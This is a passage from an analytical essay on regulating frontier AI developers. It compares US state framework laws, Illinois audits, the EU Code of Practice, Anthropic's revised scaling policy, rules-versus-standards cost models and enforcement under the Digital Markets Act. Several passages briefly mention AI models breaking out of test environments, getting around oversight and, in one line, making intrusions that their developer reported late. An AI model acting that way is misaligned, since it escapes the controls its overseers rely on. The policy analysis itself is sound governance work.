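| Officials' power to add duties | They can only recommend changes | They can add reporting and publication duties | They can only recommend changes |

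A developer might satisfy California with a paragraph on each subject, but New York's attorney general could argue that a paragraph is too short to satisfy the words "in detail" in New York's law. Most developers will probably write one framework for all three states, so the strictest wording may determine how much they publish everywhere.

The New York office also has a limited version of the CMA's power to write requirements. It can demand more information, for example about what a developer did after an incident, without new legislation. But it cannot order a developer to adopt a particular safeguard.

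### What an auditor could fault

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its rules on frameworks and transparency. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

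The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid it to take notes or make copies. In its report, the auditor must explain whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the attorney general has a right only to that redacted copy.

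California and Illinois list the same ten subjects for a developer's framework. On each subject, an auditor could fault the developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for having made a weak one.

| Subject of the framework | An auditor could fault | An auditor would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national, international and industry standards | Claiming to follow a standard and not doing so | Choosing an undemanding standard |
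| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how to test for them | Skipping a promised test | A threshold so high that no current model reaches it |
| 3. Safeguards that depend on the test results | Leaving out a promised safeguard | A safeguard that users can easily get around |
| 4. Reviewing risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Releasing a model without the review | A review that approved a serious risk |
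| 5. Using outside assessors | Cancelling a promised outside test | Giving the assessors very little to do |
| 6. Updating the framework | Missing the yearly review | An update that removes a safeguard |
| 7. Protecting unreleased weights | Giving access to staff who should not have it | Protection against criminals but not against foreign states |
| 8. Identifying and responding to incidents | Ignoring the response plan | A slow response plan |
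| 9. Internal governance | Leaving a promised safety post empty | Giving the post to someone with little authority |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Failing to assess a model as promised | Wide use of a model that staff barely understand |

Suppose a developer's framework classes a model as dangerous if it breaks into a test network in at least nine of ten attempts. The developer promises to have an outside team spend ten days attacking the safeguards of any such model. A new model succeeds eight times, and the developer releases it without the outside test. The auditor can check the logs to confirm that the developer ran all ten attempts and counted the successes honestly. If it did, the auditor has to report compliance, even though a model that breaks in eight times out of ten is obviously capable of harm. If the model had succeeded nine times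 and the developer had given the outside team only six days, the auditor would have to report a material deviation.

The law does set some minimum. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an empty document would not qualify. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and could point out that the people who run the tests report to the executive who wants the release. But the auditor's recommendations concern how to improve compliance. The auditor may also say that a threshold is too high, although the developer does not have to lower it.

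Audits of company accounts are more demanding in this respect, because every company has to meet accounting standards written by outside bodies, whereas a frontier developer writes the standard for its own audit. Few organisations have the experience to audit frontier developers. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that no well-established bodies yet exist for broad external review of its risk reports. Illinois will at least create paying customers for such bodies.

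The required audit covers only the section of the statute on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own plan for responding to incidents but need not check whether it had told the state about them.

### The European route

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. These duties are broader than the American ones and apply regardless of what the provider has promised. Evaluations, for example, must use methods that reflect the state of the art. The duties are too general to guide an engineer's work, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

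Like the American laws, the Code's chapter on safety and security has the developer write a framework, but it constrains the content more tightly. A signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable by that definition. Its security measures must protect against insiders as well as outside attackers.

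The Code also gives the regulator more information than the American laws do. A signatory sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office, largely unredacted, within five business days of adopting it, and normally delivers a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. Signatories need only give the public summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

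Signing is voluntary, and most of the leading developers signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the signatory follows the Code. This is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that the Act gives to providers that follow a harmonised European standard. Such a standard is meant to replace the Code eventually.

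Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories, but has to show the Commission that it meets them adequately in some other way. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a non-signatory compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. For example, where the Code normally calls for outside evaluators to test a model, a non-signatory might use a separate internal team and offer evidence that this team finds as many faults as outsiders do. The guidelines also warn that a non-signatory may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

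So the Code influences even companies that reject it, although it does not formally bind them. The more important difference from the American laws is that the Commission can object to a framework's content. In the test network example, it could tell the developer that a threshold of nine successes in ten does not adequately mitigate the risk. A developer has less certainty under this system, because it can follow its framework fully and still be in breach.

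### When a developer weakens its own framework

Under all three state laws, a developer may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification need not show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

Because developers have 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, a developer that discovers its new model needs a safeguard it has not built could delete the safeguard from its framework, release the model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the version on the developer's website still bound it, or that leaving the old version there was misleading, but neither argument is certain to succeed. A rule that changes take effect only on publication would prevent this and add almost no burden.

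The best-known example of a weakened framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The old policy set stricter safeguards for each higher level of capability. Anthropic pledged to stop developing and deploying a model if it reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy dropped this pledge.

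Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could, for example, significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create new biological weapons, it recommends that every developer have security that can stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections, which it designed mainly against less capable attackers.

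Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that better models exist by the time they finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the highest of RAND's security levels was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

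These reasons reflect a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it paused while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had reserved the right to do so if others did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the commitments were more binding.

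Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation, and that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also found that Anthropic had changed one of its thresholds. The old policy required a written case for safety once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The new policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and makes the written case only a recommendation to the industry.

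Williams and Freund became more favourable to the new policy after studying the details. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months that would also cover some models it uses only internally. The old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not keep, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

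Developers have the same reason not to admit crossing a threshold when the law makes their frameworks binding. If even the developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, an auditor will find it very hard to fault the developer for deciding it has not.

SB 53 was in force at the time but had little to do with this. Anthropic's legally binding document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published just before the law took effect. Anthropic said then that its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, so a change to that policy did not by itself require a justification under the statute. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly", though a developer can still abandon a commitment in its legal framework if it announces this.

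Any developer can divide its promises in the same way, putting modest ones in the document that carries penalties and ambitious ones in a document that doesn't. One advantage of this division is that the company can experiment with the voluntary policy. For example, the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

The statute did influence what the compliance framework covers. Williams and Freund note that the new voluntary policy no longer mentions radiological risks, nuclear risks or cyberattacks. The compliance framework includes all three, which SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk. A legislature can thus make a developer address dangers it might otherwise leave out, even if the legislature can't be sure the developer will address them well.

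### Whether developers should write their own duties

The main argument for letting developers write the content of their duties is that they know their own systems best. A legislature would probably choose the tests badly, and a regulator would have to learn most of what it needed from the developer anyway, as the CMA did from Google.

Safety practices are also changing too fast to fix in law. Anthropic, for example, designed its thresholds for biological risks carefully, but found after two and a half years that it couldn't apply them clearly. Similarly, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill, he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis. Published frameworks and test results would supply some of the evidence he wanted.

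Promises that companies write for themselves have also had effects. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on the full set of safeguards the policy requires at that level of risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its policy as a success, but outsiders can see that the filters and the other companies' policies exist.

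The strongest objection is that a duty to keep one's own promise sets no minimum and can even penalise the more careful company. If one developer promises to have three outside teams test each model and manages only two, while another promises no outside tests and arranges none, only the first has broken the law, although its models are better tested. Lawyers at both companies would advise promising less next time. Publicity partly counteracts this, because journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks, but a developer that sells mainly to businesses may not lose much by looking less careful than its competitors.

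California and New York both considered setting a minimum standard but dropped it. California's SB 1047 would have restricted the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. New York's original act would have forbidden large developers to release such models, but an amendment replaced that ban with California's current approach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair, because nobody could say precisely what counted as an unreasonable risk. The amendment addressed it by letting developers decide for themselves.

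Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy strengthen the case for a minimum. It concluded that it could not adopt certain safeguards unless its competitors did too. A law that holds each developer to its own promises does nothing to fix this, because the competitors can promise less. A common minimum would bind every developer within the law's reach. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

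Supporters of the American laws can answer that a minimum would be premature, because regulators cannot judge such arguments when even the people who designed the tests find them ambiguous. This is a good reason not to put a numerical threshold for biological risk into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave every subject to the developer. Security engineers, for example, have long experience of controlling who can copy valuable files, so a legislature or regulator could require basic protection for model weights now and let developers choose capability tests until the science improves. Several federal proposals would have outside bodies write such standards.

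Some of the ten subjects are also less about technical knowledge than about who bears the risk. A developer is well placed to estimate how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon. But it has no special knowledge of how much of that risk the public should accept, and it profits from the release while other people would suffer most of the harm. The American laws leave both questions to the developer. The EU also has the developer answer them first, but the Commission can reject its answers.

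## Flexibility: when to fix a duty in advance, and how fast it can change

If the European Commission decides that a developer's safety measures are inadequate, the developer learns what the law required only after acting on its own interpretation. A legislature could avoid this by working out the details in advance, but it would have to pay for the research, and developers would have to follow the resulting rules until the legislature changed them.

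### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, whereas an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

A rule usually takes more work to make than a standard, because somebody has to study the question first, but it usually takes less work to apply. Under a standard, drivers have to predict what a court will think, and the court then has to work it out. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules.

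Lawmakers do the work of making a rule only once, but a standard takes extra work every time somebody applies it. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar. Millions of drivers use the same roads, so it takes less work for one official to study a road than for every driver and court to do so. If a situation comes up once in ten years, most of the research for a rule would be wasted.

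Two short formulas express the comparison:

Cost of a rule = Mᵣ + (n × aᵣ)

Cost of a standard = Mₛ + (n × aₛ)

- n is the number of occasions on which someone has to apply the law.
- Mᵣ and Mₛ are the costs of making the rule and the standard.
- aᵣ and aₛ are the average costs of applying each of them once. They include the firm's effort to work out what to do, the authority's effort to check, and the expected harm from the firm getting it wrong.

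The rule is cheaper if n is greater than (Mᵣ − Mₛ) ÷ (aₛ − aᵣ), which is the extra cost of making the rule divided by the saving each time someone applies it.

Because n is the number of occasions on which a duty applies, it can be large even though the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. A single developer may decide thousands of times a year who can copy its model weights, so a rule on access could soon be worth the effort of writing it. Developers much more rarely have to decide whether to release the first model with some new and dangerous ability, so a standard may be better for that decision.

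Kaplow also distinguishes the timing of a law from its level of detail. The common objection that rules forbid harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies mainly to simple rules. A ban on connecting a model under test to outside systems would still be a rule if it had twenty exceptions. The fair comparison is between a detailed rule and a standard that courts apply with equal care.

The CMA's requirements for Google are rules by Kaplow's test, because Google can read them before it acts. The UK regime delays writing rules until an authority has studied the firm. This delay has drawbacks, as does keeping a rule after the facts have changed.

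### Adding the cost of time

The next two terms are not in Kaplow's article. They are an extension of his comparison, made here for duties on frontier developers:

Cost of a fixed duty = Mᵣ + (n × aᵣ) + (h × O)

Cost of a flexible duty = Mₛ + (n × aₛ) + (h × D)

- h is the expected loss in each month that developers work without an up-to-date duty.
- O is the number of months for which the fixed duty is out of date.
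- D is the number of months that the regulator spends deciding what the flexible duty requires.

Suppose a legislature wants five developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Each releases four models a year, so over three years someone has to apply the duty 60 times. These figures are invented. The legislature can name the tests in the statute, or it can require "adequate" testing and let a regulator decide what is adequate for each developer. Both laws would take effect on the same day.

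The fixed duty costs £20 million to research and write, and each application costs £0.2 million. The flexible duty costs £5 million to write, but each application costs £0.6 million because the regulator and the developer have to discuss each model. The expected loss without an up-to-date duty is £1 million a month, equivalent to a one in 10,000 chance each month of a £10 billion disaster.

After 30 months, a new kind of danger makes the tests in the statute useless, and the legislature does not replace them before the three years end. The regulator needs eight months at the start to decide what counts as adequate, and another four to revise its decision when the danger changes.

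| £ million | Fixed duty | Flexible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Making the duty | 20 | 5 |
| Applying it 60 times | 12 | 36 |
| Total in Kaplow's comparison | 32 | 41 |
| Loss from time, if the danger changes after 30 months | 6 | 12 |
| Full total | 38 | 53 |
| Loss from time, if the danger changes after 12 months | 24 | 12 |
| Full total | 56 | 53 |

The fixed duty is £15 million cheaper if the danger changes after 30 months, but £3 million more expensive if it changes after 12. With these figures, a fixed duty has to stay up to date for at least 15 months to be the better choice.

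The flexible duty costs less than the fixed one only because the regulator revises it. If the regulator never revised its first decision, the flexible duty would also be out of date for the last 24 months and would cost £73 million, much more than the fixed one.

If the expected loss were £10 million a month instead of £1 million, the costs of making and applying the duty would hardly matter. The fixed duty would then be better as long as it was out of date for less than about 13 months, which is close to the 12 months the regulator spends deciding. For severe risks, then, legislators should mostly ask whether the legislature or the regulator would leave developers without a good duty for longer.

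Whether a fixed duty is worth its cost depends on how similar the developers' systems are, as well as how often the duty applies. If the systems differed so much that the statute needed a separate £20 million list of tests for each, making the fixed duty would cost £100 million. Each list would apply only 12 times, but would have to apply about 38 times to repay its extra cost.

The formula doesn't account for a developer knowing its own costs better than the regulator does. The developer may exaggerate them when the two discuss what is adequate, which would make the flexible duty weaker than it looks. The formula also assumes that a legislature can get a good rule by funding enough research. On a question such as how much Anthropic's models help with biology, where even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, no amount of funding would have produced a good rule at the time.

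### Eight questions about each duty

Nobody can put reliable figures into such a formula, so legislators need questions they can answer with what they know. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes eight. It uses "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards, and classifies duties by how specific they are, from "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a prescribed testing protocol. It recommends asking the questions separately for each duty, because a single law can reasonably be precise about one subject and vague about another.

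Four of the questions set an upper limit on how specific a duty should be:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce them?
- How important is it for firms to know exactly where they stand?
- How closely do the firms' interests match the public's?

The other four help to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should supply the details:

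- How much expertise and information does each of them have?
- How often will the duty need updating, and how hard is it for each of them to update it?
- How closely do their own interests match the purpose of the law?
- Can the body that hands over the work supervise the one that receives it?

A developer that profits from taking risks with other people's safety may interpret a vague duty as weakly as it can, but it will also look for loopholes in a precise one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this conflict of interest favours vague or precise duties, and conclude that developers need close supervision in either case.

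Technical experts are not automatically the best choice to supply the details of a duty. A standards body may know more than a regulator, but it is often slow because it needs agreement among many members, and companies that want low compliance costs may dominate it. A regulator may have the opposite bias and care only about avoiding accidents, however much its rules hold back useful products.

### Reporting and testing

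Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Reporting information about models was one of the best understood. Officials already knew which categories of information they wanted, and many developers published model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague duty to be open would probably produce very little disclosure. Regulators routinely collect information from companies and are less exposed to industry influence than standards bodies. Schuett and colleagues therefore favour a specific duty, with a regulator writing the details after consulting companies and civil society.

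Testing for dangerous abilities was much less well understood. A model's results depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what it can do by giving it tools, better instructions or further training. Effective techniques differ between models, and a developer's staff know best which ones work on theirs. Schuett and colleagues concluded that legislatures, regulators and even standards bodies should all avoid detailed testing rules for now. A law could require developers to test for certain types of ability, involve independent outsiders and consider the results before a release, but it should not prescribe the tests.

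Schuett and colleagues treated most of the other practices more like testing than like reporting. They wanted broad duties to prevent misuse, check training data, do safety research and write a policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. They thought the law could be more precise about labelling AI-made material and handling reports of ordinary software flaws. Security fell in between, because attacks specific to AI were still poorly understood but national security agencies knew a great deal about protecting valuable files from foreign states.

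They expected duties to become more specific as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise. Duties can also become broader over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants, but moved towards broader duties from the 1990s because the rules had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island and operators found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because nuclear technology came from the military and the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did.

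### What has changed since 2024

Reporting has become more specific, as Schuett and colleagues recommended, although American regulators did not write the details. President Biden's 2023 executive order told federal officials to collect information from developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State legislatures partly replaced it with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. A president could end the federal reporting duty in a day, whereas the states' duties will last until a legislature votes to change them. Whether such quick repeal counts for or against flexibility depends on whether the duty was a good one.

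The states' precise wording also shows that a legislature can write a poor rule on a well-understood subject. Their narrow definition of an incident leaves out a theft of model weights that has not yet caused harm, even though it was clear without new science that officials would want to know about such a theft.

Testing has changed much less. Neither the state laws nor Article 55 of the AI Act prescribes particular tests, and Anthropic's difficulties with its biological thresholds suggest that it was right to leave them unspecified.

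Other developments are less favourable to the 2024 proposal. Schuett and colleagues wrote that a typical scaling policy includes a promise to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The state laws do not require such a promise, and Anthropic has dropped its own.

The American states have also adopted only half of the recommendation. Schuett and colleagues accepted broad duties only if a well-staffed regulator would examine how each developer met them, perhaps through officials based permanently in its offices, and could correct inadequate practices. No official in the three states has these powers, though the European Commission can at least reject a developer's measures.

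The proposal also assumes that a regulator can judge whether a safety practice is adequate much more easily than it can write detailed rules for it. This seems plausible for security, because an inspector can try to copy a protected file without having designed the protection. The assumption seems weaker for dangerous abilities, because even the designers of a test may find its results ambiguous. A regulator could still require the developer to run a better test or wait, but it would be about as uncertain as the developer.

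### The speed of AI progress

How quickly a duty becomes outdated depends partly on how fast models improve. One common measure of that improvement is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

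METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a time horizon of about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for its Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since lowered its values for recent models by up to a fifth. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, in which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

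The measure has become unreliable for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it listed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos as "at least" 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks available, its results don't show the upper limit of what it could do. If a legislature set a statutory threshold at 20 hours, nobody could currently measure well whether a model had reached it.

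The table shows how much task length would grow during several regulatory delays, assuming it doubles every four months. The delays are rounded.

| Delay | Months | Task length grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| UK: opening the Google search investigation to the first requirement | 17 | 19 |
| UK: designating Google to the first requirement | 8 | 4 |
| UK: consulting on the first requirement to imposing it | 4 | 2 |
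| EU Digital Markets Act: designation to the deadline for compliance | 6 | 3 |
| Illinois: signing the law to the start of framework and audit duties | 18 | 23 |

These delays cover different stages. The six months in the EU give a gatekeeper time to comply with duties that the legislature has already written. The British periods end when the CMA imposes a requirement, and Google then gets more time to comply. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that the part of the publisher requirement that lets publishers control the use of individual pages needed a further nine months. That part takes more than two years from investigation to compliance.

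The 17 months may overstate how long the UK regime will usually take. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* notes that the publisher requirement was the first the CMA had imposed under the Act, and an authority using new powers has to work out its procedures as it goes. Illinois also looks slower than it is, because California has required the same large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. The main duty still to come for them is the annual audit.

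Legislatures can move faster than regulators. The EU's new bans on AI systems that produce abusive sexual imagery began to apply about a year after the Commission proposed the bill that carried them. The CMA took longer to get from opening its investigation to imposing its first requirement, although the EU had the advantage of amending an existing law.

A duty does not go out of date every time the length of software task that a model can complete doubles. Such a doubling does not make the model twice as dangerous, and some duties, such as a ban on false statements about risk, hardly depend on capability. A list of tests that a model must fail before release goes out of date much more easily, because models may be far below the danger level when officials start to consult and above it when they finish.

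### Where the delay comes from

The CMA spent about nine of its 17 months deciding whether to designate Google. It will not have to repeat that work for each new requirement during the five years of the designation. An authority can therefore complete this step before it knows which duties it will need. Under the UK Act, early designation would place fairly little burden on a firm, since designation alone imposes no conduct requirements.

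For AI, this is a good reason to designate the leading developers early. If an authority waited until a new danger appeared, it would spend the most urgent months proving that a well-known company was important. Early designation would not help with a newcomer that reached the frontier unexpectedly, so an automatic threshold would still be useful. The EU's presumptions show how much time thresholds can save. As van den Boom, Hinck and colleagues point out in *The Iterative Nature of Digital Regulation*, the Commission designated six gatekeepers between May and September 2023. When they wrote, the CMA had opened investigations into only two companies.

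Some of the remaining delay was the CMA's choice. According to its case page, the Act allowed it to consult on requirements and designation at the same time. Instead, it published a roadmap of possible measures in June 2025 and consulted on the first requirements seven months later. If it had consulted in June and taken the same four months to decide, the publisher requirement could have come in late October 2025, about seven months earlier than it did. The CMA used the extra time to discuss its plans with the affected businesses, and may have written better requirements as a result. A safety authority facing an urgent danger could reasonably draft requirements while it decided whom to designate.

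After designation, the speed of regulation depends on how often the authority writes and revises requirements. Van den Boom and colleagues, of the SCiDA research team, describe the British and European regimes as a series of attempts in which a firm proposes a way to comply, the authority accepts or rejects it, and other businesses react. They do not expect the first round of enforcement to produce the best result. They also predict that the two regimes will end up requiring similar things, despite their different designs, because both will respond to the same markets. This is still a forecast, since they wrote before the CMA had designated any firm.

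If they are right, a legislature should care more about how quickly the authority can revise a duty than about perfecting the first version. The CMA took nearly four months after designating Google to prepare its proposals and another four to impose the first requirement. At eight months a round, an authority could revise a requirement about seven times during a five-year designation, but only if it had enough staff to start each round as soon as it finished the last. An authority that is busy writing requirements for other developers may never revise the first version.

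Authorities have other reasons to leave old requirements unchanged. A developer that has spent money on compliance may oppose any change, even to a duty it originally disliked. Officials may also fear that revising a requirement will look like admitting a mistake. A statute can counteract this by requiring the authority to decide at fixed intervals whether to keep, change or withdraw each requirement, and to publish its reasons. Existing safety requirements should stay in force until the authority has decided. If they expired first, a developer could benefit from the authority's delay.

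Even a diligent authority would struggle to revise its requirements every four months, and developers could hardly keep up if it did. Some duties can avoid this problem by adjusting automatically. For example, the invented requirement on isolating models under test made the developer try again to break out of a test environment before testing a more capable model there. A developer that builds three stronger models in a year has to repeat the check three times, and the authority needs to revise the text only when the check stops working.

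## Finding breaches, punishing them and stopping dangerous work

Such a check is useful only if the developer carries it out, and outsiders would not normally notice if it didn't. Suppose a developer's staff skip the check to save time, leave open a connection to an unapproved server, and run a new model on a series of hacking exercises. A regulator would have to learn about the test and prove a breach before it could impose a penalty. If the test was still running, the regulator would also need a way to stop it.

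### How a regulator finds out

| Source of information | What it could reveal about this test | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | The developer's official procedure and its number of tests | The developer writes it, perhaps months later |
| Incident report | That the model reached an outside system | The developer has to notice first |
| Auditor | That the records contain no break-out check | Audits may be yearly and cover only a sample of tests |
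| Whistleblower | Who skipped the check, and why | Few people know, so the developer may guess who spoke |
| Inspection | The open connection itself | Inspectors may arrive after the test has ended |
| Access to the model | How well the model can attack networks | The model looks the same whether or not staff skipped the check |

Competition regulators rely heavily on what firms report about themselves. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must report on its compliance at least once a year and have a compliance team separate from its business operations. An independent senior manager leads the team and reports directly to the management body. *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act* (Tzanaki and Nowag, 2026) describes the team as essentially a private monitor that the company pays for. A safety law could require a similar team and give it access to every test log.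 The developer would still pay the team's salaries, but the regulator would have a contact inside the company whose job includes cooperating with officials.

Incident reports arrive sooner. Illinois requires them within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. Even a developer that wants to report can be late, as Anthropic was in reporting intrusions by its own models.

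A whistleblower could supply evidence missing from the logs, such as a message from a manager telling staff to skip the check. Illinois forbids retaliation against covered employees who report violations or serious risks to public safety, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer has to know that the check was compulsory before reporting that somebody skipped it. Whistleblowers therefore benefit from precise duties, whether a legislature or a regulator writes them.

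Testing the finished model is a poor way to investigate how its developer behaved. It can show that the model is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak, which matters for a decision about release. To investigate the skipped check, officials need records, interviews and visits. The British digital markets regime also lets the CMA make a firm perform a specified demonstration or test. A safety authority with the same power could make the developer run the break-out check while inspectors watched.

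### What the regulator has to prove

A regulator has to establish what the law means and what the firm did. A clear ban makes the law easier to interpret, but it helps establish what the firm did only if people outside the firm can see its conduct.

Outsiders can help enforce the EU's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent, because anybody can download an app and see what it does. People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used its powers over online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A ban on testing hacking abilities with an open connection could be worded just as clearly, but no member of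 the public could bring a case, because the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

Even visible conduct can take a long time to prove. Google's search results are public, but the Commission needed 153 pages to explain its decision that Google had favoured nine of its own services in them, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Much of the work in such a case is deciding what counts as favourable treatment and answering the company's defence. A safety regulator would often have to do similar work and also uncover hidden facts.

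Legislators can reduce the difficulty by making the firm prove that it complied. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to demonstrate their compliance to the Commission. When Apple defended its restrictions on app developers, the Commission found that Apple had not shown that they were objectively necessary and proportionate.

In the invented case, the law could require the developer to keep a signed record of every break-out check. The regulator would then have to prove only that this test had no record, not that the open connection was dangerous or that the model had used it. Inspectors would still have to repeat some of the checks, because a developer could forge records or keep perfect records of careless checks.

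The law may also require proof of what the developer knew or should have known. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. Skipping a written requirement would probably be at least negligent, but missing a software flaw that nobody knew about might not be. A criminal ban is harder still to enforce, because prosecutors normally have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. An American attorney general seeking a civil penalty generally has to show only that a breach is more likely than not.

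### The Digital Markets Act's record

Gatekeepers have had to comply with the Digital Markets Act since 7 March 2024. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven proceedings over suspected breaches and concluded three of them, according to A&O Shearman's *Two Years Of The DMA* (2026). The Commission concluded two more in July.

| Company and conduct | Months from duty to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
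| Apple: making it hard to remove apps or change the default browser | 13 | No fine; Apple changed its software |
| Apple: stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers | 13 | €500 million |
| Meta: making users accept personalised advertising or pay | 13 | €200 million |
| Google: favouring its own services in search | 28 | €460 million |
| Google: restricting developers in the same way as Apple | 28 | €430 million |

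The remaining two cases concern Apple's terms for developers who distribute apps outside its store and a Google policy that demotes parts of some publishers' websites.

The case that ended without a fine is the most encouraging, because Apple made its changes during the investigation. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission closed that case the same day it fined Apple and Meta in the other two cases.

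The fines did not end the disputes. In 2024 Apple allowed other app stores on iPhones, but charged developers €0.50 for each first annual installation above a million. After the fine in April 2025, it relaxed its rules on links to outside offers and introduced more complicated fees. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), each concession came with new terms that helped Apple keep its market position.

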